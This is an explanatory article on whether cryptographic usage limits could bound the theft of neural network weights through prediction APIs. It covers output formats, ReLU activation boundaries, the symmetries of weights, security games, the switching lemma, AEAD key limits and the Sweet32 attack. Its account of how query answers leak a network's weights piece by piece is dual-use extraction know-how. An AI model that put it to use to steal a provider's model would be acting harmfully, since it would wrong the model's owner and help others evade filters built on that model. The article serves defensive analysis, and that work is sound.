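# Can cryptographic query bounds limit the theft of neural network weights through an API?

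## What is secret in a deployed model, and what does an API user see?

Model extraction is the reconstruction of a machine-learning model by someone who can send it inputs and read its answers but cannot access the files that store it. Cryptographers study a similar problem. An attacker may collect many outputs of a cipher, so its designers try to state how many the owner can release before the secret key is in danger. Whether anyone can state such a number for a neural network depends on what each answer reveals and on what should count as theft.

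### Weights, inference and the API

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, passes them through layers of multiplication and addition, and returns another list. The adjustable numbers in these layers are called weights, or parameters. Here, the term includes biases, the constants that each layer adds. Training sets the weights through many small corrections that bring the outputs closer to the right answers on a set of examples. The network's architecture is the number of layers and the width of each. Running the trained network on a new input is called inference.

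A company that wants to sell inference without releasing the weights keeps the network on its own machines and offers access through an API (application programming interface). A customer's program sends an input over the internet and receives an answer. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the usual arrangement, with the architecture and parameters hidden from customers. An input together with its answer is a query, and a system that outsiders can query but not inspect is an oracle.

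Money is one reason for the secrecy. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) cites a Google model of 340 million parameters whose training hardware cost 61,000 dollars per run, and notes that the search for a good design often costs more than the final training. The other reason is security. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) notes that someone with a spam filter's weights can easily write messages that evade it, and that a face recogniser's weights can allow someone to reconstruct identifiable pictures of particular people. The paper assumes that the attacker knows the architecture and that only the weights are secret.

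### What an answer can contain

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into cat, dog, fox and wolf. For one photograph, its last layer produces raw scores, called logits, of 2, 1, −1 and −2. Most classifiers then turn the logits into probabilities with a function called softmax, which raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. The provider can show API users all of this output or very little of it.

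| Form of answer | What the user receives | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 2, 1, −1, −2 | Nothing |
| All probabilities | 0.6964, 0.2562, 0.0347, 0.0128 | The common level of the logits |
| Rounded probabilities | 0.70, 0.26, 0.03, 0.01 | Also the fine detail, above all in small scores |
| Top-k scores (here k = 2) | cat 0.6964, dog 0.2562 | How fox and wolf divide the rest |
| Label and score | cat 0.6964 | How the other three divide the rest |
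| Label only | cat | Everything except which score is highest |

Softmax itself removes very little information. Logits of 12, 11, 9 and 8 would give the same probabilities, so a user can't tell whether a constant has been added to every logit, but the difference between two logits is exactly the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Rounding makes this calculation less precise, especially for small probabilities. From 0.70 and 0.26, a user can still place the gap between the cat and dog logits between 0.96 and 1.02 (the true gap is 1). The gap between fox and wolf is also 1, but from 0.03 and 0.01 the user can only place it between 0.5 and 1.95.

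The table follows Jagielski and colleagues' list, except for the row on rounding, which a provider can combine with any numerical answer. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) compares the raw output to a complete ciphertext and the other forms to properties of a ciphertext. Of these forms, the raw output leaks the most and the label, which is the predicted class, leaks the least. Access that returns only the label is called hard-label access.

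Real services have moved along this scale. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) found that the prediction services of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned high-precision confidence values along with the label. Today's best-known APIs serve language models, which choose one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time from a large vocabulary. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page, a user can request log probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, though support varies by model. Google Cloud's *GenerationConfig* page describes a similar option. Anthropic lets customers call its Claude models with OpenAI's software through a compatibility layer. According to its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page, this layer ignores requests for log probabilities and always leaves that field of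 the response empty, so the customer gets only text. This text differs slightly from the label in the table because a language model normally draws each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

### A network of two units

The mathematics of extraction is clearest for ReLU networks. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) computes a weighted sum of its inputs, passes the sum on if it is positive, and otherwise outputs zero. Take a network with two inputs, x and y, and two such units:

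u = max(0, x − 1)

v = max(0, y + 1)

output = 2u + v − 4

The label is "yes" when the output is above zero and "no" otherwise. For the input x = 2, y = 2, the units give u = 1 and v = 3, so the output is 2 + 3 − 4 = 1 and the label is "yes". For x = 0, y = 0, the output is −3, so the label is "no".

Each unit is either on or off, which divides the plane of possible inputs into four regions. Within each region, the output is a linear function of the input.

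| Region | Units on | Output |
|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 1, y ≤ −1 | neither | −4 |
| x > 1, y ≤ −1 | u | 2x − 6 |
| x ≤ 1, y > −1 | v | y − 3 |
| x > 1, y > −1 | both | 2x + y − 5 |

The line x = 1, where u switches between off and on, is the activation boundary of u. The line y = −1 is the activation boundary of v. The output is continuous across these lines, but its slope changes abruptly. To the left of x = 1, changing x does not affect the output, and to the right, increasing x by 1 raises the output by 2.

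A decision boundary, as distinct from an activation boundary, is the set of inputs at which the label changes. Here it consists of the points where the output equals zero. In the lower part of the plane, it runs up along x = 3. At (3, −1) it meets the activation boundary of v and turns to follow the line 2x + y = 5. At (1, 3) it meets the activation boundary of u, turns again, and runs left along y = 3. It can turn only at activation boundaries, because the output follows a single linear formula within each region between them.

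A user who receives exact outputs can see the change of slope along x = 1 at every height, but a user who receives only labels can detect it only at (1, 3), where the decision boundary has its corner. Hard-label access therefore hides nearly all of the length of the activation boundaries.

Large networks have the same structure with far more pieces. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) reports that in trained networks the number of linear regions typically grows as a polynomial in the number of units. The polynomial's degree is the input dimension, which is often a thousand or more for image classifiers. But the pieces are not independent, because the same weights generate all of them. Rolnick and Körding (2019) describe the resulting structure in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*. Units in the first layer have flat activation boundaries, like the two lines above.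 The boundaries of deeper units bend, and for almost all networks (under a mild assumption about the regions) they bend exactly where they cross the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer. The size of each bend depends on the weight between the two units. Rolnick and Körding proved that, when the boundaries of connected units intersect, the pattern of boundaries determines both the architecture and the weights of the hidden layers, up to two ambiguities that no amount of querying can remove.

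### What no query can reveal

If we replace u in the small network with max(0, 3x − 3) and change its output weight from 2 to 2/3, two of the secret numbers triple and a third shrinks, but every output stays the same. The slope still changes by 2 at x = 1, because 3 × 2/3 = 2. An outsider can observe the product of the unit's incoming and outgoing weights, but not the individual weights. An outsider also can't tell which of the two units the developer stored first.

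Both ambiguities hold in every ReLU network. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) states them for whole layers. Reordering the units of a hidden layer does not change the network's output if the next layer's weights follow the same order, and neither does multiplying all of a unit's incoming weights by a positive number if its outgoing weights are divided by that number. The number has to be positive because ReLU(ax) = a·ReLU(x) fails for negative a. Queries can therefore identify at most a family of interchangeable weight settings, which *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) treats formally as an equivalence class.

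Rolnick and Körding note that every architecture has networks for which reordering and rescaling are the only symmetries, but that a non-negligible set of networks has others. The simplest source of extra ambiguity is a dead unit, one that never switches on. Whether a unit is dead can depend on the inputs that the API accepts. If the small network took only values between 0 and 1, as a service for scaled pixel values might, u would always be zero, and the API's answers would not reveal its weights.

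Labels leave even more about the weights undetermined than scores do. Doubling the last layer of the example, so that the output becomes 4u + 2v − 8, changes every score but no label. With several classes, one can also add the same affine function of the input (a linear function plus a constant) to every logit without changing which logit is highest, as *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) observes.

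These symmetries barely protect the owner, since any member of the family works as well as the original. Chen and colleagues treat the parameters as a cryptographic "key", which has 64 × m bits for a network with m parameters of 64 bits each. Because of rescaling, the attacker needs one fewer number per unit, which leaves 64 × (m − n) bits for n units. For one network from the literature, with 100,480 parameters and 128 units, this is about 6.4 million bits. A modern cipher key has only 128 or 256 bits, but ciphers are designed so that an attacker cannot work out the key a piece at a time. In a ReLU network, each unit has its own boundary, which can let an attacker recover the weights piece by piece.

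### What counts as a copy

Jagielski and colleagues sorted the possible aims of an attacker by how close the copy has to be.

- Exact extraction means the same architecture and the same weights. The symmetries rule it out for ReLU networks, and Jagielski and colleagues include it only as a strawman.
- Functionally equivalent extraction means a copy that gives the same output as the original on every possible input. Its weights may be any member of the family.
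- Fidelity extraction means agreement on inputs from some chosen distribution, mistakes included. Jagielski and colleagues measure it by how often the two labels match.
- Task accuracy extraction means a copy that gets the right answer as often as the original does, whether or not the two agree.

The last two aims, accuracy and fidelity, are easy to confuse. If the original and the copy are each right on 95% of photographs, they can still disagree on up to 10%, because they can err on different ones. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) connects the difference to motive. A thief who wants to stop paying for the API cares about accuracy and would be pleased with a copy that corrected the original's errors. An attacker on reconnaissance, who plans to study the copy to fool the original, needs fidelity.

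The usual way to get an accurate copy of a model is distillation, which means training a new network on the original's answers. This copies the model's behaviour but not its weights. Jagielski and Papernot describe an experiment that ran the owner's training procedure twice, to simulate an attacker who knew the training data, architecture and optimiser. Random starting weights, the random order of the examples and even small irregularities in the graphics chips were enough to make the two resulting networks differ. A query limit that protected the weights could therefore still allow a copy good enough to compete with the original. A claim that some number of queries is "safe" means little unless it specifies the attacker's aim.

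For the weights, the relevant aim is functional equivalence, but perfect equality on every input is an awkward standard. Computers round their arithmetic, and Jagielski and colleagues proved that even someone who holds both sets of weights faces an NP-hard problem, one with no known fast general solution, in deciding whether two networks always agree. Carlini and colleagues therefore allow for two kinds of slack. Two models f and g are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs S if

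Pr[ |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ, for x drawn at random from S.

Here ε is the largest output error that counts as agreement, and δ is the share of inputs on which the copy's error may exceed ε. A copy of the small network with −4.001 in place of −4 is off by 0.001 everywhere, so it is (0.001, 0)-equivalent to the original on any S. Carlini and colleagues extracted a network with about 100,000 parameters, and their copy matched the original to within 2⁻²⁵ (about 3 × 10⁻⁸) on all inputs.

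The choice of S matters as much as ε and δ. A copy that leaves out the unit u is perfect on inputs between 0 and 1, with ε and δ both zero, but gives the wrong output nine times out of ten on inputs spread evenly between 0 and 10. Tramèr and colleagues encountered this problem in 2016 and reported two error rates for each stolen model, one on data like the training data and one on points spread uniformly over the whole input space.

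The definition also assumes there are scores to compare. For hard-label access, Chen and colleagues relax it so that the copy need only match c × f(x) for some fixed positive c. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* measures functional success by label agreement under a stated distribution, and measures the accuracy of the recovered parameters separately.

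### From identifiability to cryptanalysis

Mathematicians asked whether a network's outputs determine its weights long before anyone sold access to one. Robert Hecht-Nielsen posed the question, and Héctor Sussmann and Eduardo Sontag answered it for networks with one hidden layer. In 1993 Fefferman and Markel, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, announced that for networks with any number of layers, apart from special cases, complete knowledge of the outputs fixes the architecture and all the weights, up to reordering and changes of sign. (Their units used the smooth function tanh, for which sign changes take the place of rescaling.) Fefferman's *Reconstructing a neural net from its output* gives the full account. Complete knowledge means knowing the output for every possible input, so the theorem does not give a number of queries that would be enough. Eric Baum had studied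 how much computation learning a network takes. His 1991 result, described in Baum and Lang's *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, showed that a learner who can choose its own queries can learn networks of up to four hidden threshold units in polynomial time, although learning such small networks from given examples alone is NP-hard. The subject became a security problem in 2016, when Tramèr and colleagues copied models through the live services of Amazon and BigML. They had trained the target models themselves, in their own accounts, and their copies matched the targets on every input they tested. In 2020 Carlini and colleagues called model extraction "a cryptanalytic problem in disguise", in which the weights are the key and each query is a plaintext that the attacker chooses. They noted that cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that withstand such an attacker,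 and that nobody designs neural networks with that attacker in mind.

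## How do cryptographers define security against an attacker with a limited number of queries?

When cryptographers design against an attacker who chooses the queries, they follow a rule older than computers and assume that the attacker knows everything about the system except the key.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In January 1883, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a reliable military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. Commanders have to correspond for an unlimited time, cannot change their arrangements at will, and should never carry a paper that would help the enemy read their dispatches. His second requirement was therefore that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into the enemy's hands without harm.

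Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean hiding the material part of a system, such as its tables, code books and machines, but not its key. He thought the French army's code book was unfit for war because many people would need a copy, and the army could lose one in any engagement involving a holder, even if every holder was honest. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

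Once the enemy knows the method, only the key can keep a message secret. A key suits this role because it is short and replaceable. Kerckhoffs's third requirement was that correspondents be able to remember the key without notes and change it at will. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, point out that people who cite him often forget the part about changing keys.

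Kerckhoffs warned against relying too heavily on key changes. Some officers accepted a cipher that held for only three or four hours, because orders soon become outdated and a new key would stop the enemy from reading further messages. He replied that a besieged commander's message to a relieving army can stay sensitive for much longer. An enemy who breaks one message can also immediately read every other message encrypted under the same key, and in a long campaign nobody can count on changing keys in time.

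The principle lets designers keep a method private, but they have to judge its strength as if the enemy had it. Under that assumption, Kerckhoffs thought a cipher could not be mathematically unbreakable and asked only that it be unbreakable in practice. Bellare and Rogaway (2005) similarly write in *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* that every modern system is breakable in principle, and that the question is how long it takes to break.

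### The security game

For a century after Kerckhoffs, cryptographers trusted a cipher if clever people had tried and failed to break it. *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* (Rogaway, 2004) dates the change to 1982, when Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali mathematically defined what it means for encryption to keep a message private. Such a definition must state what the attacker may do and what counts as success. Cryptographers usually write it as a game between an attacker and a challenger, a program that acts as the honest key owner.

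1. The challenger picks a secret key K at random. The attacker knows the cipher F in full but not K.
2. The attacker sends an input X₁, and the challenger returns F(K, X₁), the cipher's output under that key.
3. The attacker studies the answer, chooses X₂, and carries on for up to q queries. The queries are adaptive, which means that each input may depend on all the earlier answers.
4. The attacker stops and gives a final output. A rule fixed in advance determines whether that output wins.

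In the key-recovery game, the attacker wins by correctly outputting the secret key K. Its advantage is its probability of winning, averaged over the random choice of key and any random choices the attacker makes. A blind guess at a 128-bit key wins with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, so an advantage near that figure is little better than guessing, while an advantage near 1 is a complete break. In games that a coin flip would win half the time, the definition of advantage subtracts that one-half probability.

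An example from Bellare and Rogaway shows why the number of queries matters as much as the length of the key. The key is a 128-by-128 matrix of bits, and the cipher encrypts a 128-bit input by multiplying the matrix by the input, modulo 2. The key has 16,384 bits, too many to find by trying every possibility. But encrypting an input with a single 1 in position j produces the j-th column of the matrix, so after 128 queries the attacker has the whole key and an advantage of 1. A long key gives no protection if each answer reveals a separate piece of it, and the weights of a ReLU network have the same problem.

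The game lets the attacker get encryptions of any input it chooses, which few real attackers can do. Rogaway concedes that this assumption may look unrealistic, but he argues that good ciphers such as AES (the Advanced Encryption Standard, the most widely used cipher today) seem to meet the strong definition anyway. Designers can also easily build on the definition and prove things about what they build. Weaker, more realistic definitions have not been as useful.

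### Concrete and asymptotic security

One attacker's advantage says little about a cipher, since a cleverer attacker might do better. The definition therefore covers all attackers at once. For a given game, a cipher is secure at the level (t, q, ε) if

Adv(A) ≤ ε for every attacker A that runs for at most time t and makes at most q queries.

The definition limits an attacker's resources but not its strategy, so "every attacker" includes those using methods that nobody has thought of yet. By convention, t also includes the size of the attacker's program, so that an enormous table of precomputed answers stored in the program counts toward the limit.

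In *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (2000, first version 1997), Bellare, Desai and colleagues worked out this style of definition for encryption. They treat the largest advantage any attacker can reach as a function of its resources, and they count queries separately from time. Earlier authors had left queries out, since nobody can make more queries than they have time for. Bellare and colleagues objected that the two resources are very different in practice, because pairs of plaintext and ciphertext are usually harder to get than computing time. Each query needs an answer from someone who holds the key, so the key holder can limit the number of queries, but can't limit how much computing power the attacker buys.

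O'Neill, in *Foundations of Applied Cryptography*, uses the concrete form to give one possible meaning of "80-bit security". For every n from 1 to 80, an attacker limited to 2⁸⁰⁻ⁿ steps and 2⁸⁰⁻ⁿ queries should have an advantage of at most 2⁻ⁿ. An attacker with 2⁴⁰ of each would succeed with a probability of at most 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. With 2⁷⁰ of each, the maximum is about one in a thousand.

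The older form of definition is asymptotic. It describes a family of ciphers with a security parameter n, such as the key length, that can grow without limit. The family is secure if every attacker whose running time is polynomial in n has only a negligible advantage, meaning one that eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n² and every other inverse power of n as n grows. This definition classifies a family as secure or insecure, but it does not bound the advantage for any particular n. Suppose an attacker who makes q queries has advantage q²/2ⁿ against a cipher with n-bit blocks. That is negligible for any polynomial number of queries, so the family counts as secure. But with 64-bit blocks, the advantage reaches 1 at q = 2³², about four billion queries. AES has only 128-bit blocks, so a statement about what happens as n grows does not apply to it.

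Bellare and colleagues compared studying security only asymptotically to asking only whether a computational problem has a polynomial-time solution, which would leave out most of the study of algorithms. Rogaway adds that the concrete form never defines "secure", because it does not specify how small ε or how large t and q must be. He is content to leave that to the people who use the cipher. An owner who wants to set a query limit needs the concrete form, because only it relates the number of queries to a probability of harm.

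### Pseudorandom functions

So far, the attacker's goal has been to find the key. This is a poor test of a cipher, because a cipher can protect its key without hiding the message. Bellare and Rogaway describe a cipher that ignores its key and returns every input unchanged. No attacker can do better than guessing the key, however many queries it makes, because the outputs contain no information about it. A less extreme cipher encrypts the first half of each block with AES and leaves the second half readable, and its key is as hard to find as an AES key.

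Cryptographers prefer to require that a cipher's outputs look like those of a function chosen completely at random. This single requirement covers many narrower ones, such as that the ciphertext must not reveal half of the message or any single bit of it. If designers listed the narrower requirements separately, they would have to add more for each new use of the cipher.

A random function works like a program that starts with an empty table. When an input first arrives, the program picks an output at random and records it in the table. If the same input comes again, the program returns the same output. Knowing the output for one input doesn't help anyone predict the output for another. There are 65,536 possible functions from three-bit inputs to two-bit outputs. For inputs and outputs of 128 bits, the number is 2 to the power of 128 × 2¹²⁸, while AES with a 128-bit key provides only 2¹²⁸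 functions, one for each key.

To test whether this tiny selection passes for the whole, the challenger secretly sets up one of two worlds. In the real world, it picks a key K and answers each query with F(K, X). In the random world, it answers with a random function. The attacker makes its queries and outputs 1 if it believes it is in the real world and 0 if not. Its advantage is

Adv(A) = Pr[A outputs 1 in the real world] − Pr[A outputs 1 in the random world].

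An attacker that always outputs 1, or that flips a coin, has an advantage of zero. F is a pseudorandom function if every attacker with practical amounts of time and queries has only a small advantage. The cipher that multiplies by a secret table does not meet this definition. It always maps an input of all zeros to all zeros, while a random function with 128-bit outputs does so with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. An attacker can therefore get an advantage of 1 − 2⁻¹²⁸ with a single query, although recovering the cipher's key took 128 queries.

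Security against distinguishing implies security against key recovery. Bellare and Rogaway prove this by turning any key finder into a distinguisher. Suppose that a program B can find the key of F after q queries. The distinguisher runs B, forwards B's queries to the unknown function, and passes the answers back. When B names a key, the distinguisher tries it on one fresh input. It makes one more query and compares the answer with what F would give under the named key. If the two agree, it outputs 1. In the real world, they agree at least whenever B has found the right key. In the random world, the fresh answer has nothing to do with anything B has seen, so they agree only by luck, with a probability of one divided by the number of possible outputs. Therefore

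key-recovery advantage of B ≤ distinguishing advantage + 1/(number of possible outputs).

For 128-bit outputs, the last term is 2⁻¹²⁸. If no distinguisher does well with q + 1 queries, no key finder does well with q. The same test would also detect an attacker that never finds the key but can predict an answer it has not seen. The reverse implication fails. A cipher that returns its input unchanged is perfectly secure against key recovery, but one query is enough to tell it from a random function.

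### Three grounds for a bound

Cryptographers can justify a value of ε with a proof about an idealised object, a reduction to another problem, or the failure of all attempts so far to find a better attack. These justifications differ greatly in how much they guarantee.

In an idealised model, the analyst replaces the cipher with a truly random object and calculates the attacker's chance of success. The result holds even against unlimited computing power, because a random object has no hidden structure to search, so the attacker can learn about it only from the answers to queries. The number of queries is then the only resource that matters. Nobody can deploy such an object, however, because a random function on 128-bit inputs would need a table with 2¹²⁸ entries.

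A reduction connects the ideal calculation to a real system by showing that any attacker who breaks the system could also solve another problem believed to be hard, with a stated loss of efficiency. The argument about key finders above is a reduction. Bellare and colleagues gave reductions for the standard ways of encrypting long messages with a block cipher, which encrypts one fixed-length block at a time. In counter mode, the sender encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and combines the results with the message. If no attacker can tell the underlying function from a random one with an advantage above ε, then no attacker with comparable resources can break the privacy of counter mode with an advantage above 2ε. In cipher block chaining (CBC), an older mode, the sender mixes each block of the message with the previous block of ciphertext before encrypting it. The bound for CBC is 2ε + m(m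 − 1)/2ⁿ for m blocks of n bits. The second term remains even if the cipher is perfect. Bellare and colleagues also found attacks that come within a constant factor of these bounds, so no better proof could remove that term.

Both ceilings contain ε, the advantage against the block cipher itself, and for AES nobody has a proof that ε is small. Bellare and Rogaway are frank about what stands in its place, which is the statement that "we have been unable to find effective attacks" from people with enough skill and experience. They turn such statements into explicit conjectures. For DES, the older American standard with a 56-bit key, they suggest a ceiling on the advantage in telling it from a random permutation, a random rearrangement of all the possible blocks:

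c₁ × (number of DES computations the attacker can afford)/2⁵⁵ + c₂ × q/2⁴⁰,

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. The first term stands for trying all the keys. The second stands for linear cryptanalysis, a statistical attack that recovers a DES key with a probability of at least one half from 2⁴⁴ queries. Trying all the keys needs only about two queries but 2⁵⁵ computations. A conjecture written before anyone had found statistical attacks would have had no reason to include a term for queries at all. For AES, the conjectured denominators are both 2¹²⁸, since nobody had found anything much better than trying keys.

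The limits engineers apply in practice rest on all three grounds. An ideal-model calculation supplies the formula in q, a reduction extends it to the real protocol, and decades of failed attacks justify leaving out the term for the cipher. A single publication can overturn a conjecture based on failed attacks. Proofs can also contain mistakes, but others can check for them, while nobody can check whether a better attack remains undiscovered.

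### The switching lemma

The best-known bound of the idealised kind concerns a small difference between block ciphers and random functions. A block cipher must be reversible, so under any one key it never gives the same output for two different inputs. At best, it behaves like a random permutation. A random function will eventually repeat an output by chance. An attacker can therefore send many different queries to an unknown function and look for a repeated output. If one appears, the function cannot be a block cipher.

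The switching lemma states that this test is essentially the best available. For blocks of n bits, any attacker that makes at most q queries can tell a random permutation from a random function with an advantage of at most

q(q − 1)/2ⁿ⁺¹.

Until the random function repeats an output, the attacker cannot distinguish it from a random permutation. A set of q answers contains q(q − 1)/2 pairs, and the two answers in each pair match with probability 1/2ⁿ. The probability of at least one match is at most the sum of these probabilities, which is the formula above. The same reasoning about pairs explains why two people in a room of 23 are more likely than not to share a birthday, so cryptographers call an attack that looks for a repeated output a birthday attack.

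If an attacker makes q = 2³² queries, or about 4.3 billion, q(q − 1) is nearly 2⁶⁴. The bound is then about 2⁶⁴/2⁶⁵, or one half, for 64-bit blocks, and about 2⁶⁴/2¹²⁹, or 2⁻⁶⁵, for 128-bit blocks.

| Block length | Bound on the advantage at 2³² queries | Queries at which the bound reaches one half | Data encrypted by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 0.5 | 2³² | 32 gigabytes |
| 128 bits | 2⁻⁶⁵, about 3 in 10²⁰ | 2⁶⁴ | 256 exabytes |

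The figure for 64-bit blocks is close to what an attacker can achieve. Bellare and Rogaway prove that looking for repetitions gives an advantage of at least 0.3 × q(q − 1)/2ⁿ, as long as q is not much above 2ⁿᐟ², the square root of the number of possible blocks. At 2³² queries, the best achievable advantage is therefore between 0.3 and 0.5.

The advantage grows with the square of the number of queries, so ten times as many queries increase it a hundredfold. The formula does not include the key's length. Triple-DES applies DES three times to get a longer key but keeps the 64-bit block, so it resists a birthday attack no better than DES does.

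### From a bound to a usage limit

An engineer turns a bound into a limit by choosing the largest advantage that seems tolerable and solving for q. *Usage Limits on AEAD Algorithms* (Günther, Thomson and Wood, 2026) does this for the encryption methods in common use on the internet. AEAD, or authenticated encryption with associated data, keeps messages private and lets the receiver detect forgeries. The draft, last updated in September 2026, represents the consensus of the Crypto Forum Research Group, which advises internet standard-setters.

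The most common method of this kind is AES-GCM, which uses AES in a form of counter mode. For q messages with a total length of s blocks, Günther and colleagues give the bound

confidentiality advantage ≤ (s + q + 1)²/2¹²⁹.

This is a slightly rounded form of the switching lemma for 128-bit blocks. The sum s + q + 1 counts the calls to AES, with about one for each block, one for each message to compute its authentication tag, and one for the key as a whole.

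For example, Günther and colleagues take a target of 2⁻⁵⁰ and messages of up to 128 blocks, which is enough for an ordinary internet packet of 1,500 bytes. If every message has the full length, s + q is 129q. Setting the bound equal to the target gives 129q ≈ 2^39.5, so one key can protect about 2^32.5 messages, or six billion. The number of messages scales with the square root of the target, so a target that is 1,024 times stricter reduces it only by a factor of 32.

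The draft limits forgery attempts separately from encrypted messages. One method, AES-CCM-8, protects each message with a shortened tag of 64 bits. At the same target, its users can encrypt about 2^30.4 messages but can tolerate only 2^13 forgery attempts, about 8,000. For ChaCha20-Poly1305, the formula sets no limit on encrypted messages. Its core is not a permutation, and the analysis treats it directly as a pseudorandom function, so there is no switching term. The draft takes its bound for that method from a 2023 analysis that corrected one from 2014, and Günther and colleagues warn that applications should not treat any of the limits as rigid.

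The formulas assume that the cipher itself has no weakness. They also leave out key guessing, which an attacker can always do on its own computers with only a few queries to check the result, so no usage limit can reduce that risk. Against a 128-bit key, 2⁸⁰ trial encryptions succeed with probability 2⁻⁴⁸. Günther and colleagues thought that much computing costly but not completely implausible in 2025.

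TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, has such a limit. It sends data in records of up to 2¹⁴ bytes, or 2¹⁰ blocks. *RFC 9846* (Rescorla, 2026), the current specification of TLS 1.3, requires the two sides to change keys before one AES-GCM key has protected 2^24.5 full-size records, which is about 24 million records or 390 gigabytes. This limit comes from the AES-GCM formula. That many records contain 2^34.5 blocks, and squaring this number and dividing by 2¹²⁹ gives 2⁶⁹/2¹²⁹ = 2⁻⁶⁰, the confidentiality target that Günther and colleagues report for TLS.

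### What happened when nobody enforced the limit

Many systems kept using 64-bit ciphers for years, even though the birthday bound for these ciphers was well known. In *On the Practical (In-)Security of 64-bit Block Ciphers*, Bhargavan and Leurent (2016) note that people had dismissed the threat as impractical because an attack needs some knowledge of the plaintext and a repetition leaks very little. In CBC mode, two equal ciphertext blocks must come from equal inputs to the cipher, so an eavesdropper can work out how the two plaintext blocks differ, but not what either of them is.

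That small leak reveals a secret block if the attacker already knows the other block. A web browser sends the same login cookie with every request to a site, and most of the rest of each request is predictable. *Sweet32* (2016), Bhargavan and Leurent's website about their attack of the same name, describes a test in which a malicious web page made the victim's browser send requests over one long Triple-DES connection while an eavesdropper recorded the encrypted traffic. The first repetition came after 25 minutes. They expected to need about 785 gigabytes to recover a 16-byte cookie, but recovered it after 610 gigabytes and 30.5 hours. They never learned the Triple-DES key or found any weakness in the cipher. Triple-DES was therefore still secure by the standard of key recovery, even though the attacker could log in as the victim.

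Hardly anyone applied the bound, although it was correct. Bhargavan and Leurent's conference slides note that Rogaway had advised changing keys well before 2³² blocks, while an international standards document allowed the full 2ⁿᐟ² blocks, at which point the attacker's advantage is already substantial. TLS libraries and browsers did not change keys at all. OpenVPN, a popular VPN program, changed them once an hour in one mode and never in the other. A fast connection can carry 32 gigabytes, or 2³² blocks of 64 bits, in less than an hour.

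Switching to a cipher with 128-bit blocks removes the problem. Where that was impossible, Bhargavan and Leurent advised OpenVPN users to change keys after every 64 megabytes. This is very effective because the formula squares the number of blocks encrypted under each key. If a single key encrypts the 785 gigabytes of the full attack, the formula predicts nearly 300 repetitions. If the key changes every 64 megabytes, each key encrypts only 8 million blocks, and the chance of a repetition under that key is less than 2 in a million. The same traffic then uses about 13,000 keys, and the chance of at least one repetition across all of them is about 2%.

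### An attacker who faces many keys

Changing keys often, or serving many customers, gives the attacker many targets. If breaking any one of them is enough, the attacker's chances add up. Günther and colleagues give the general rule that the advantage against u keys is at most u times the advantage against one. They forbid using single-key limits wherever a protocol changes keys or runs several connections, although they allow that an application might tolerate a higher advantage when the attacker can't choose whose key is broken.

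The rule matters most for guessing keys offline, because the attacker can compare each guess with the traffic of every user. Suppose the attacker can run 2⁷⁰ trial encryptions. Its chance of finding a single 128-bit key is 2⁻⁵⁸. With 2²² keys (about four million) to attack, the rule allows a chance of success of up to 2⁻³⁶, which is about 16,000 times the target of 2⁻⁵⁰.

Protocol designers can do better than the general rule. TLS 1.3 combines a secret random value with the number that labels each message, so the attacker can no longer test one guess against everybody so cheaply. For protocols built in this way, cryptographers have proved a bound for AES-GCM in which the number of keys does not appear:

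advantage ≤ (q + v) × L × B/2¹²⁷.

Here q and v are the total numbers of encrypted messages and forgery attempts across all keys, L is the maximum message length in blocks, and B is the largest number of blocks that any single key encrypts. The bound assumes that the attacker does no more than about 2⁷⁰ trial encryptions. Under this bound, changing keys more often lowers B, which directly raises the total number of messages that all users may send. If each key protects at most 2²⁰ messages of 128 blocks, then B is 2²⁷, and a target of 2⁻⁵⁰ allows 2⁴² messages in total, or over four trillion, compared with six billion for a single key. Both the general rule and the better bound require every key to be random and independent of the others, so that learning about one key doesn't help an attacker against another.

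## Can the cryptographic definition be carried over to a neural network?

A security game needs a keyed function, an attacker who chooses inputs, and a rule for winning. The first two carry over almost unchanged to a neural network behind an API if the weights are treated as the key, as Carlini and colleagues proposed. The rule for winning is harder to carry over, and so is the assumption that the key is random.

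### The parts of a cipher and the parts of a network

Block ciphers and ReLU networks also have similar internal structures, which Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) compare piece by piece in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* Both repeat one kind of step many times. Each step has an affine part, which multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant, and a nonlinear part. The nonlinear part consists of ReLUs in a network and S-boxes in a cipher, which are small tables that replace one short string of bits with another.

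| Cipher | Neural network | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Secret key | Weights | Training produces the weights; nobody draws them at random |
| Plaintext | Input | Ciphers take bits, networks take real numbers |
| Ciphertext | Answer | A network's answer is usually much shorter than its input |
| Published design | Architecture | The owner may keep it private |
| Round | Layer | AES multiplies by public matrices, a network by secret ones |
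| S-box | ReLU | A ReLU is linear on each side of zero |

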